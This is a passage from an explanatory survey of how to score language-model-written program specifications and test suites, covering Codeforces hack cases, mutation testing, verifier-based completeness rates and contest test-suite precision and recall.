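The tests that come with a programming task usually contain valid inputs and right outputs. Agarwal and colleagues took invalid inputs and wrong outputs from the "hacks" on the contest site Codeforces. After a program has passed the official tests, another competitor can submit an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, it becomes an invalid case for the benchmark. If the input is valid, the site runs the program and checks its output, which gives either a right pair or a wrong pair containing a real program's mistake.

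The benchmark has 581 problems. Each problem has on average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. Agarwal and colleagues kept an invalid input only if it broke a condition of the problem, such as a limit on a number's size, because malformed text would fail before it reached the precondition. They also checked that converting each case to Rust values and back reproduced the original text exactly, since a faulty conversion would mean testing the wrong case.

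One problem asks for a way to pair up all the integers in a range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only required at least one number in each pair to be odd. For the range 3 to 6, it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. An attacked program had produced this output. Another problem asks for four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula. The same model defined a way to compare rectangles but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepted rectangles that weren't the best.

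Agarwal and colleagues tested six models as agents that could run Verus on three sample cases, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The middle column of the table gives the share of specifications that accepted every valid input and right output. The last column gives the share that also rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

| Model | Accepts all valid and right cases | Correct on all four kinds |
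|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Adding the invalid and wrong cases lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's rate from 77% to 58% but lowered Gemini's by less than 5 points, so Gemini's lead grew from about 6 points to 20. Leaving out these cases therefore inflates scores and distorts comparisons between models. The agents' sample cases were all ones that the specification should accept, so the agents could not use them to detect a specification that was too weak.

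A low rate doesn't always mean that a model misunderstood the problem. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failures, 54 were specifications that didn't compile, and compile errors were even more common among the three weakest models. Agarwal and colleagues also compared specifications with ordinary code on problems where every input has one right output. Of 187 such problems where GPT-5.3-Codex's specification had failed, the model wrote a correct Python program for 153.

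Repeated runs show how much chance affects results on individual problems. Over three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex's overall success rate stayed between 55.9% and 57.8%, but the model succeeded on only 34.8% of the problems in all three runs and on 75.6% in at least one. A single run therefore gives a fairly stable benchmark average but is much less reliable for judging whether the model can specify a particular problem.

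### Altering the outputs of a reference program

Most software has no competitors trying to break it. Misu and colleagues instead generate their cases from a reference implementation. They collect candidate inputs from an automatic test generator, boundary values, and a search for inputs that distinguish the reference from altered versions of it. They then run the reference on each candidate. If it returns normally, they count the input as valid and the output as right. If it crashes or times out, they count the input as invalid.

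For each task, they score a specification on five right pairs, chosen to exercise as much of the reference as possible. They make wrong outputs by altering each right output in up to five ways. If the right output is an integer $y$, for example, the wrong outputs are $y-2$, $y-1$, $y+1$, $y+2$ and, unless $y$ is 0, 0.

This procedure takes little effort, but it treats the reference's behaviour as the author's intent. One task in Faria and colleagues' study requires a non-empty array, but the program handles an empty one safely. Misu and colleagues' procedure would label the empty array valid and penalize a precondition that follows the requirement. The procedure also finds no invalid inputs if the reference never fails, which happened for 55 of the 120 tasks in the smaller benchmark and 146 of the 662 in the larger one.

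Misu and colleagues applied the measure to 14,934 Java contracts that had already passed verification, and counted a postcondition score of at least 0.75 as adequate. Of these contracts, 65.2% had an adequate acceptance score, 40.1% had an adequate rejection score, and 35.6% had both. These figures include the quarter of contracts that score zero automatically because they lack a postcondition or came with changed code. About 48% of the remaining contracts were adequate on both scores, so the automatic zeros explain only part of the shortfall.

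In 18.9% of cases, a contract accepted every right output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Daikon, which infers conditions from observed runs, produced many contracts like this. For a function that returns the absolute value of a number, a typical postcondition required the output to be one of three observed results if the input was one of three observed values. Every correct run satisfies this condition, but it rules out almost nothing.

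To test whether five pairs were enough, Misu and colleagues rescored 360 specifications with twelve pairs. The share that reached a given threshold changed by about 2 points on average and by at most 5.6, so they treat differences of up to about 6 points as too small for the measure to distinguish. This shows that the scores are stable, but not that they are accurate, because the extra pairs came from the same reference and generator.

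To check the scores' accuracy, two doctoral students with Java experience rated 100 verified specifications without seeing the scores, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The adequacy test, which uses both postcondition scores, matched their verdict on 67. Most of the mismatches came from preconditions that rejected valid inputs, a fault the test can miss. For example, if each test pair has the same number of altered outputs, a contract that excludes one of five valid inputs can still score 1 for acceptance and 0.8 for rejection on the postcondition. An evaluator should therefore also require a high acceptance score for the precondition.

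The significance of the 67 matches also depends on how many specifications the students judged adequate. If they had approved 35, a measure that failed every specification would have matched their judgments on 65. The 67 matches are therefore weak support for using the combined test to judge individual contracts.

Some errors in the measure make scores too low. The stubs can't represent a method that changes an array in place, and the verifier's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding. A low score on such a method may be due to the test rather than the contract.

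### How unfaithful specifications pass

The most obvious cause of false passes is a shortage of tests. If a specification gives the wrong answer on $F$ of $T$ available tests, a random sample of $k$ tests exposes it with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{T-F}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}.$$

Suppose a specification accepts 5 of 55 wrong outputs. A sample of 5 wrong outputs would catch it 39% of the time, and a sample of 25 would catch it 96% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues used this formula to estimate what their results would have been with fewer tests. The models' success rates fell sharply as the first tests were added and levelled off at roughly 25 to 50 tests of each kind, so more tests like the existing ones would find few new failures. The calculation can't account for faults that none of the available tests expose.

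Altered outputs may also be too easy to reject. For the arrays `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]`, the postcondition for common elements should accept only `[2,3]`. It correctly rejects `[2,3,4]`, because 4 isn't in both arrays, and `[2,2]`, because 2 appears twice. But it wrongly accepts outputs that leave out a common element, such as `[2]`, so only a test with such an output shows that it is too weak. Lahiri argues that altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models actually make, which is an advantage of taking them from attacked programs.

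Small changes to a number can have the same problem. For example, the faulty search postcondition allows any position holding $k$. If the right answer is 1 in each of five tests, the altered outputs are −1, 0, 2 and 3. The postcondition rejects all four when $k$ occurs only once in the array, but on the array $A$ with $k=20$, it rejects −1 and 0 and accepts 2 and 3. If only one of the five tests uses $A$ and the others have no repeated elements, the rejection score is 18 out of 20, well above the threshold of 0.75, although the postcondition omits the main point of the task.

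If no test reaches a branch of the program, the scores don't measure what the specification requires there. For the method that swaps the case of a letter, tests on lowercase letters alone wouldn't reveal that the postcondition doesn't constrain the output for uppercase ones. Misu and colleagues' five pairs cover about 98% of the branches in the reference programs, so this problem should be uncommon in their results. But tests can cover every branch and still miss an important case. For example, arrays without repeated elements can exercise every branch of a program that finds the leftmost match, but they can't distinguish the leftmost match from any other.

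A different problem arises when an input has several right outputs but the evaluator has recorded only one. Faria and colleagues include a binary search that may return any position of the target. For the array `[1,4,4,6]` and the target 4, both 1 and 2 are right, and their program returns 2. If we alter this output as Misu and colleagues do, we get 0, 1, 3 and 4, and mislabel 1 as wrong. A faithful postcondition accepts 1, so it scores only 3 out of 4 for rejection. A postcondition that requires the last position is too strong, but gets perfect scores for both acceptance and rejection.

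The Codeforces checker can recognize several right outputs for the same input, so the labels from hacks don't depend on a single recorded answer. This matters for the 92 of the 581 problems in which some input has more than one right output. However, a specification that is too strong can still pass if the suite includes none of the right outputs it rejects.

Faria and colleagues handle the problem by asserting that the answer is 1 or 2. They then add two statements that the verifier should *not* be able to prove, that the answer is always 1 and that it is always 2. If the verifier proves either, the postcondition is too strong. They test preconditions the same way, with calls on invalid inputs that should fail to verify. When they compared the contracts for all 110 programs with expert versions, they found four that differed. Three had preconditions that were too permissive, and one had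 a postcondition that was too strong. The ordinary tests had missed all four, but Claude Opus 4.5 corrected them all with feedback from the added statements.

With these statements, a failed proof counts as a good result, so a contract that is too strong can pass only because the verifier lacks a hint. It is safer to put each right output in its own stub and require a proof that the specification accepts it.

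## Scoring a specification by the buggy programs it rejects

An evaluator can collect programs that do the task incorrectly, run them, and check whether the specification rejects their outputs. It is easier to make a wrong output by adding 1 to a correct answer, but few real programs make that mistake.

The idea comes from *mutation testing*, which software testers have used since the 1970s to judge a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called *mutants*, and puts one small fault into each, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a missing line. The tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed. Tests that miss many mutants would probably miss real bugs too. To score a specification, researchers use it in place of the tests and measure the share of mutants it rejects.

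### Wrong programs written by a model

Endres and colleagues adapted the method to Python postconditions. Let $r$ be the reference implementation, $T$ a set of valid test inputs and $M$ a set of wrong programs. A postcondition $Q$ gets a score only if it first accepts the reference's output on every test:

$$\forall x \in T.\ Q(x, r(x)).$$

The score is the share of wrong programs whose output violates $Q$ on at least one test:

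$$\text{score}(Q) = \frac{|\{m \in M : \exists x \in T.\ \neg Q(x, m(x))\}|}{|M|}.$$

Without the first condition, the postcondition `false` would score 100%, since it rejects every program, including the correct one. A postcondition also gets full credit for rejecting a program even if it rejects the program's output on only one test out of hundreds.

Endres and colleagues built $M$ from wrong programs written by GPT-3.5 rather than by making small operator changes to the reference. A mutant made that way differs from the reference in only one or two places, whereas a real wrong program may have a quite different structure. Small changes also miss subtle bugs that arise when someone writes the program another way, for instance with a different kind of loop or library function. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test. For problems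 with few failures, they asked for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. They then kept only one program from each group that failed exactly the same tests. This left between 4 and 233 wrong programs per problem, with a median of 55.

Removing repeats stops one common mistake from dominating the score, but it also discards how often the model makes each mistake. If 50 of 60 wrong solutions fail the same tests, those 50 count as one program in $M$. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean the postcondition would catch 90% of the wrong programs GPT-3.5 writes next.

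### Four wrong programs for one task

The duplicates task shows how much depends on the choice of programs. For the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the reference returns `[1,3,4]`. The count assertion requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. Suppose $M$ contains four programs:

| What the program does | Output | Count assertion |
|---|---|---|
| keeps one copy of each number | `[1,2,3,4]` | rejects |
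| always returns an empty list | `[]` | accepts |
| drops the repeated numbers and reverses the rest | `[4,3,1]` | accepts |
| returns only the repeated numbers | `[2]` | rejects |

The assertion rejects two of the four buggy programs, so it scores 50%. If the evaluator's set lacked the middle two programs, the same assertion would score 100%. More test inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those two programs satisfy the assertion on every input.

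The third program is wrong only if the author cares about order. If the author doesn't, a faithful specification would accept the program and score at most 75%. When an otherwise good specification accepts a few members of $M$, an evaluator should read those programs before concluding that the specification is too weak.

### Results from 2023

Endres and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an open model called StarChat on the 164 HumanEval problems, using a version of the benchmark with about 775 tests per problem. Each model wrote ten postconditions per problem for each prompt. The paper's summary says that GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for up to 96% of problems and that correct postconditions rejected up to 81% of buggy programs on average. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the way they fit together still matters. They come from different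 prompts:

| GPT-4, description only | Problems with a correct postcondition | Share of postconditions correct | Natural bugs rejected | All bugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 144 of 164 (88%) | 63% | 81% | 85% |
| Prompt asking for one aspect of the function | 158 of 164 (96%) | 77% | 40% | 52% |

"Natural" bugs are those GPT-3.5 made while trying to write correct programs, and "all" also includes the deliberate bugs. No single prompt achieved both headline figures. Prompts that asked for less produced correct postconditions more often, but those postconditions rejected far fewer wrong programs.

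"Correct" here means that the postcondition accepts the reference's output on every test. Endres and colleagues read 900 of GPT-4's postconditions and found that about 1.1% were incorrect but had passed the tests, all for one problem whose tests didn't adequately cover negative inputs. The first condition therefore works well on this benchmark, because its test sets are large.

In every setup, natural bugs were at least as hard to reject as the full mixture of natural and deliberate bugs, and usually harder. For StarChat's standard prompt, the rejection rates were 13% for natural bugs and 24% for the mixture, so the deliberate bugs alone must have been even easier to reject. When a model writes a wrong program deliberately, the mistake tends to be obvious, so including these programs inflates the score.

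In the same readings, nearly half of the 900 postconditions contained a check on the output's type, and those rejected only 14% of natural bugs. Postconditions that required part of the output to equal some expression rejected 82%. If such an equality defines the output completely, the postcondition is a second implementation of the function. Average scores were about 5% higher when the prompt included the reference program, apparently because more postconditions re-implemented it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Re-implementing the reference does no harm here because the reference is correct, but the same tendency leads models to copy bugs.

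Endres and colleagues also tested 525 real historical bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from Java projects. They counted a bug as caught if a postcondition passed every test on the repaired code and failed one on the buggy code. GPT-4 and StarChat, with two prompts each, together caught 64 of the 525 (12%). The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with the buggy code in the prompt, caught 47. In one of these bugs, a method in a mathematics library should have returned a line with its direction reversed, but it kept only about ten digits of the direction. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to equal the exact negative of the old one.

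### Scoring full contracts

Every test in $T$ is a valid input, so the score can't show whether a specification needs a precondition. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) reused the wrong programs to score contracts that have both a precondition and a postcondition. They also replaced the tests with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program breaks an assertion.

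One of their examples is a function that returns the largest prime factor of $n$, assuming that $n$ is greater than 1 and not prime. A postcondition from the earlier study requires the output to divide $n$ and to have no smaller divisor except 1. It passes every test, but it has no condition on $n$, so CrossHair reports $n=1$ as a bug in the correct program. It also doesn't require the *largest* prime factor, or even a prime one. For $n=12$ it accepts 1 and 2 as well as 3, and a program that always returns 1 satisfies it.

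Richter and Wehrheim counted a specification as holding if CrossHair found no violation on the reference within 60 seconds. With the older prompt, which asks only for a postcondition, 86.6% of GPT-5's specifications passed the tests, but only 13.0% held under CrossHair. With a prompt that asks for a full contract, the figures were 89.0% and 81.1%. Much of the drop to 13.0% occurred because the older prompt didn't ask for a precondition. Across the three models, 76% to 82% of the postcondition-only specifications failed because they allowed inputs that the reference precondition excludes. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the reference precondition to both kinds of specification, the full contracts led by only about 10 points.

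The full contracts also rejected more wrong programs. With the reference precondition supplied, CrossHair exposed every wrong program for 14% to 30% of the full contracts that held, compared with 7% to 12% of the specifications from the older prompt.

Tests and CrossHair gave the same contracts different scores. Of GPT-5's full contracts that held on the reference, 39.5% rejected every wrong program when tested on inputs already known to trigger its bug. The figure fell to 29.9% when CrossHair had to find such inputs itself, because it missed some that exist. The 39.5% figure is therefore the better measure of whether a contract captures the intent. Someone who plans to use the contract with CrossHair to find bugs can expect a rate closer to 29.9%.

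### When a failed proof counts as a rejection

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, use a verifier in a stricter way. Their benchmark, FormalBench, asks models to write contracts for 700 Java programs. If a contract verifies against the original program, the evaluator uses a mutation tool called Major to make small changes to the program and runs the verifier again on each mutant. The *completeness rate* of a contract $S$ is

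$$\text{CR}(S) = \frac{|\{m \in M : \text{the verifier does not prove that } m \text{ meets } S\}|}{|M|}.$$

Because this measure relies on proofs, it doesn't depend on choosing the right tests. But it counts every failed proof as a rejection, so a contract can score higher just because it is hard to reason about.

Misu and colleagues demonstrate this with `changeCase`, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. Major generates 33 mutants of it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

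| Contract | Mutants that fail to verify | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 3 | 0.09 |
| Flawed: precondition too strict, postcondition too weak | 12 | 0.36 |
| Flawed, with the strict precondition removed | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact | 31 | 0.94 |

The rates rank the contracts correctly, but the empty contract should score 0, since every program satisfies it. It scores 0.09 because OpenJML couldn't prove that some arithmetic in the mutated code stays within range, a check that has nothing to do with the contract. Removing the strict precondition fixes one of the flawed contract's two faults, but OpenJML then rejects only one more mutant, and that one also fails a range check.

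An easy remedy is to run the empty contract first and discard every mutant that fails against it. Here this would remove three mutants. Two others behave exactly like the original, so no correct contract can reject them. Only the remaining 28 provide information about a contract, and the exact contract rejects them all.

Le-Cong and colleagues checked the completeness rate against human judgement on 20 model-written specifications. People labelled 8 of them complete and 12 incomplete, and compared the incomplete ones in pairs. The complete specifications averaged 0.91 and the incomplete ones 0.77, and the measure agreed substantially with the human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the incomplete specifications' rates had a spread of 0.19 around their average, so some probably scored above 0.91. The completeness rate is therefore more useful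 for comparing groups of specifications than for deciding whether a single one is complete.

### Mutants that do nothing wrong

An *equivalent mutant* is an altered program that behaves like the original on every input. For example, `changeCase` sets its output to a space and then overwrites the space on every path, so replacing the space with another character doesn't affect the result. A faithful specification accepts equivalent mutants, which lowers its score. No algorithm can recognize all of them, because deciding whether two programs behave alike is impossible in general.

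Published figures for how common equivalent mutants are differ widely. Le-Cong and colleagues used a filter to remove equivalent mutants, then inspected 232 of the rest and found that 3 (1.3%) were equivalent. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, inspected 284 mutants of Dafny programs and found that 157 (55%) were equivalent. The filter explains some of the difference, but Amaral and colleagues also inspected only mutants that had survived, whereas Le-Cong and colleagues sampled mutants whether or not they had survived. A specification can reject a wrong program but never an equivalent one, so equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors than of all mutants, and that share grows as the specification rejects more wrong programs. For example, if 13 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent and a specification rejects 95% of the others, about 62 mutants survive, and 13 of those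 (21%) are equivalent.

Amaral and colleagues' tool makes small changes to a Dafny program and checks whether each altered version, or mutant, still verifies against the program's specification. It produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of the mutants that compiled and didn't time out. The figure is 71.5% when the mutants are pooled across programs, so programs with many mutants must have tended to score lower. Nearly two thirds of the 30,459 mutants that still verified were in code that had no postcondition of its own.

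The 284 inspected mutants were all survivors from methods with postconditions, in 24 randomly chosen files. Besides the 157 equivalent ones, 77 pointed to weak specifications and 50 remained unresolved. The 77 came from only five specifications, and language models had written four of the five programs. One specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a program that inserts nothing still verifies.

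The inspection took one person eight hours, or 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that pace, reading all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take more than 300 hours. Amaral and colleagues therefore suggest running the tool on each new component during development, when there are fewer mutants to read. They also note that one surviving mutant may be enough to expose a weakness. The five weak specifications support this view, since a developer can repair a contract after seeing one program that it wrongly accepts, but cannot tell what to repair from a score of 82%.

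A mutant that fails verification may still satisfy the postcondition, so some of the study's scores are too high. Dafny proves facts about loops using *loop invariants*, conditions that hold on every pass through the loop. If a mutation breaks an invariant or stops Dafny from proving that the loop ends, verification fails even when the contract would accept every output of the mutant. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect existing code. A score for whether a contract matches a requirement should credit only the precondition and postcondition.

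Endres and colleagues avoid both problems. Every program in their $M$ returns a different output from the reference on some test, so none of them is equivalent to it, and every rejection comes with a concrete wrong output. But a wrong program that passes all the tests never enters $M$, so the score can't detect a specification that accepts it.

IronSpec, an earlier tool described by Amaral and colleagues, alters the specification instead of the program. It makes the specification stronger and checks whether the original program still verifies. If it does, the original specification was weaker than it could have been. This exposed two faults across 14 Dafny methods. But the program may also pass this check because it does more than its author requires. For example, a program for the duplicates task may preserve the order of the numbers even if the author doesn't care about order. It will then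 verify against a stronger specification that demands this, so somebody still has to decide whether the extra condition belongs to the intent.

### Averages over the specifications that verified

Most of these scores are computed only for specifications that first pass against the original program, so a model that almost never succeeds can still have a very high average. In Le-Cong and colleagues' results, CodeLlama-34B has a completeness rate of 100% but a verification success rate of 0.1%, or about one program in 700.

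When the prompt included syntax instructions and two worked examples, CodeLlama's success rate rose to 5.3% and its completeness rate fell to 60.3%. Read alone, the completeness rate suggests that the better prompt did harm. Multiplying the two rates gives a fairer comparison, because it treats every unverified specification as rejecting nothing:

| Model and prompt | Verified | Completeness rate | Product |
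|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B, no examples | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B, with examples | 5.3% | 60.3% | 3.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 10.6% | 97.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step-by-step examples | 16.6% | 89.6% | 14.9% |

CodeLlama without examples ranks first by completeness rate alone but last by the product of the two rates. The product penalizes a faithful specification too heavily when the verifier can't handle it, so an evaluator should also report each rate separately.

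The same caution applies to the 81% from Endres and colleagues' study, which is an average over only the correct postconditions. With that prompt, 37% of GPT-4's postconditions were incorrect.

### Whether mutants stand in for real bugs

A mutation score is useful only if specifications that reject more mutants also reject more of the real bugs that people and models produce. Software testers have debated whether the same is true of tests. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. Test suites that killed more mutants also found more real faults, even when they covered the same amount of code.

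Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that larger test suites kill more mutants and find more faults simply because they are larger. When they compared suites of the same size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection. But the suites with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. So mutants are a good guide for improving a set of tests, although the score is a poor predictor of how many real faults the tests will find.

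Specifications don't have a size in quite the same sense, but a contract with more clauses is likely to reject more mutants and more real bugs. None of the studies of specifications described here controls for this. Specifications also raise a problem that tests of existing code mostly don't. The wrong program that matters most may be one that implements a different reading of the requirement, such as keeping one copy of each duplicate. Changing an operator in the reference will seldom produce that program, but a model that misreads the description will readily write it. This favours Endres and colleagues' choice of mutants for measuring a match with intent.

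Their figures roughly show how far the score falls when the bugs are real. With the prompt that asks for one aspect of a function, GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 52% of the wrong HumanEval programs on average. With the same kind of prompt and no code, GPT-4 caught 35 of the 525 historical Java bugs, or 7%. The switch from mutants to real bugs can't explain the whole drop, because the Java methods also depended on other parts of large projects, only 65% of the postconditions compiled, and only 32% passed the tests on the repaired code. A cleaner experiment would score the same specifications on mutants and on real bugs in the same programs.

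To make mutations more realistic, Amaral and colleagues searched 1,475 commits in public Dafny projects for repairs that they could reverse. They derived ten new kinds of mutation from these repairs, such as using the wrong variable or swapping two neighbouring statements. Specifications rejected significantly fewer of the new mutants than of the traditional ones (66.6% against 72.7% in the pooled counts). Without the swaps, specifications reject 72.8% of the new mutants, almost exactly the traditional rate. Specifications failed to reject 60% of the swapped programs, but many of these may be equivalent to the original, because swapping two statements often has no effect on a program. The lower rate for the new mutants may therefore not support the finding that natural bugs are harder to reject.

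## Scoring tests written by a model

Models now often write the tests as well as the program. Unlike a contract, a test covers only a single case. As a postcondition, a test with input $x_0$ and expected output $y_0$ is

$$x = x_0 \Rightarrow y = y_0,$$

which accepts any output at all for every other input. A test can therefore let its author down in two ways. The expected output may be wrong, or the input may be one that a buggy program happens to handle correctly.

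Both faults can occur in the duplicates task, where the programmer wanted to drop every number that appears more than once. Suppose a model writes a test that expects `[1,2,3]` for the input `[1,2,3]`. This test is correct, but a program that wrongly keeps one copy of each number also passes it. Suppose the model then adds an incorrect test, which expects `[1,2,3,4]` for `[1,2,3,2,4]`. The program that keeps one copy passes both tests, while the correct program fails the second.

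### Two scores for a suite

A *suite* is a set of tests. It accepts a program that gives the expected output on every test and rejects any other program. To score a suite $T$, an evaluator needs a pool $C$ of right programs and a pool $W$ of wrong ones:

$$A_T = \frac{|\{p \in C : T \text{ accepts } p\}|}{|C|}, \qquad R_T = \frac{|\{p \in W : T \text{ rejects } p\}|}{|W|}.$$

These are the acceptance and rejection scores, with whole programs instead of input-output pairs. They are called the true positive rate and the true negative rate in research on programming contests.

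Simpler measures miss at least one kind of fault. The compile rate shows only that the tests can run. *Line coverage* is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and it does not depend on the expected outputs. *TESTEVAL* (2024), a benchmark for generated tests, deliberately counts the coverage of tests with wrong expected outputs, since they run the same lines as correct ones. In the duplicates example, the first test alone can run every line of a program that counts each number and then filters the list. The two-test suite therefore has 100% coverage even though it rejects the right program.

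The mutation score is $R_T$ with mutants as the pool $W$, so it doesn't measure acceptance. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) reported separate figures for the accuracy of individual tests, line coverage and the share of wrong programs rejected, which at least distinguishes the different faults.

### How accurate tests make inaccurate suites

If each of $n$ tests independently has probability $q$ of having the correct expected output, the whole suite is correct with probability $q^n$. For 20 tests with $q = 0.98$, this is about 0.67. When every input has only one correct output, a single wrong test makes the suite reject every correct program, so a model with 98% accuracy per test would produce useless suites for about a third of the problems.

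Adding tests makes this worse but improves the rejection score. The table assumes that each test is right with probability 0.98 and catches a given wrong program with probability 0.1, all independently.

| Tests in the suite | Every expected output is right | Suite catches the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.13 | above 0.99 |

Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads a requirement will probably get many of that problem's tests wrong. This concentrates the errors in fewer suites. With 20 tests per suite and 98% accuracy, the share of fully correct suites can be as low as 60%, if each faulty suite has one wrong test, or as high as 98%, if all the wrong tests are in the same suites. An evaluator can't tell where a model falls in that range from per-test accuracy alone, and so has to score whole suites.

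### Suites judged on contest submissions

Programming contests supply many programs that a judge has already labelled right or wrong, but they rarely publish their full tests, so researchers have to generate their own. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) did this for CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems, by altering the inputs of existing tests. It reports that the extra tests, along with some filtering of problems, cut the rate of false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) from 62% to 4%.

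Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked whether the same dataset's test suites accept right programs and reject wrong ones. For each of 10,166 problems, they ran up to 100 right and 100 wrong submissions, 1.72 million in all. On more than 4,000 problems, the old suites rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but accepted at most 10% of the right ones. Many of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by including a cycle in a graph that should have none. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests had valid inputs, according to model-written checkers. The dataset also had no way to accept different right outputs for the same input.

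To build the replacement suites, one model writes a program that generates inputs, and another writes a program that checks them against the problem's rules. The first model fixes any violations. A known correct solution then computes the expected outputs, and a model writes a custom checker for problems with several correct answers. The new suites have about 25 tests per problem, compared with an average of 101 in the old ones, yet over 80% more problems scored high in both directions.

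The number of such problems kept rising as Wang and colleagues went from 25 tests per problem to 98. This seems to contradict the arithmetic above, but the added tests are much less likely to be wrong here because a known correct program computes their expected outputs. Even so, *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that enlarging these suites raised the average rejection score to 89.35% but did not keep the acceptance score high. Its own suites, which a model revises based on how they perform on known solutions, reach 89.37% for acceptance and 90.89% for rejection.

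He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, report acceptance too, under the name *recall*, but replace the rejection score with *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are right. Precision depends on the pool as well as the suite. If a fraction $\pi$ of the programs are right, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi A_T}{\pi A_T + (1-\pi)(1-R_T)}.$$

A test suite that accepts 90% of correct programs and rejects 90% of incorrect ones has a precision of 0.9 when half the programs are correct, but only 0.5 when a tenth are. Precision shifted similarly for the HARDTESTGEN suites. On 1,253 problems, it was 79.2% for programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and 93.2% for programs by GPT-4o.

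Comparing suites on one pool avoids part of this problem, but the winner can change with the pool:

| Programs in the pool | HARDTESTGEN precision | HARDTESTGEN recall | TACO precision | TACO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.2% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 96.5% | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| Human contestants | 79.1% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 80.8% |

TACO is an older dataset whose test inputs a model wrote directly. Its precision is slightly higher on human programs, though it rejects many more correct ones. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to slow programs. Of the wrong programs that models wrote, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human ones. The suites He and colleagues built include large inputs to catch these programs. For example, a program might add up the distance from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path. This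 is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but very slow on a tree that is one long chain. A model that writes inputs directly can't produce a chain long enough to expose the problem.

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, measured only whether tests reject wrong programs, using 200 wrong submissions for each of 500 problems. The models supplied test inputs but no expected outputs. The best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 50.8% of the wrong programs with one input per problem and 95.7% with 20. Five inputs would have exposed 97% if each had caught programs independently, but they exposed only 82.3% because later inputs mostly caught programs that earlier ones had already exposed.

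In a second task, the model saw one wrong program and had to write an input that makes it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two expert contestants, tested on 20 of the problems, succeeded 93.3% of the time. The experts' single inputs exposed only 56.2% of wrong programs when they weren't shown a program to break, so reading the code helped them greatly. The model seems to have gained nothing from it, although the two tasks used different samples of programs. A high score for a 20-test suite is therefore poor evidence that a model can find the bug in a particular program.

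All these scores depend on the contest judges' labels. If the official tests miss a bug, the pool labels a wrong program as correct, and a better suite gets a lower acceptance score for rejecting it. Judging by its title, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) covers faults that official suites miss. Perfect scores also need caution. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that suites combining automatic generation with expert work accept 100% of correct solutions and reject 100% of wrong ones, but only among the solutions its makers had collected.

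### When the model supplies the expected output

The contest studies use correct programs to compute the expected outputs, which rules out the model's most damaging kind of error, a wrong expected output. Someone who has only a requirement has no correct program to run. Testers call the part of a test that decides whether the behaviour is right its *oracle*, and researchers were already working on generating oracles before large language models became the main way to do it.

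*TOGA* (Dinella and Mytkowicz, 2021) combined two neural networks with EvoSuite, which generates Java tests automatically. EvoSuite supplied the code that sets up and calls a method. The first network predicted whether the call should raise an exception. If it predicted no exception, a set of rules proposed candidate assertions about the result, and the second network selected among them. TOGA predicted 96% of the oracles in a held-out dataset correctly and found 57 real bugs, 30 of which no other method in the comparison found.

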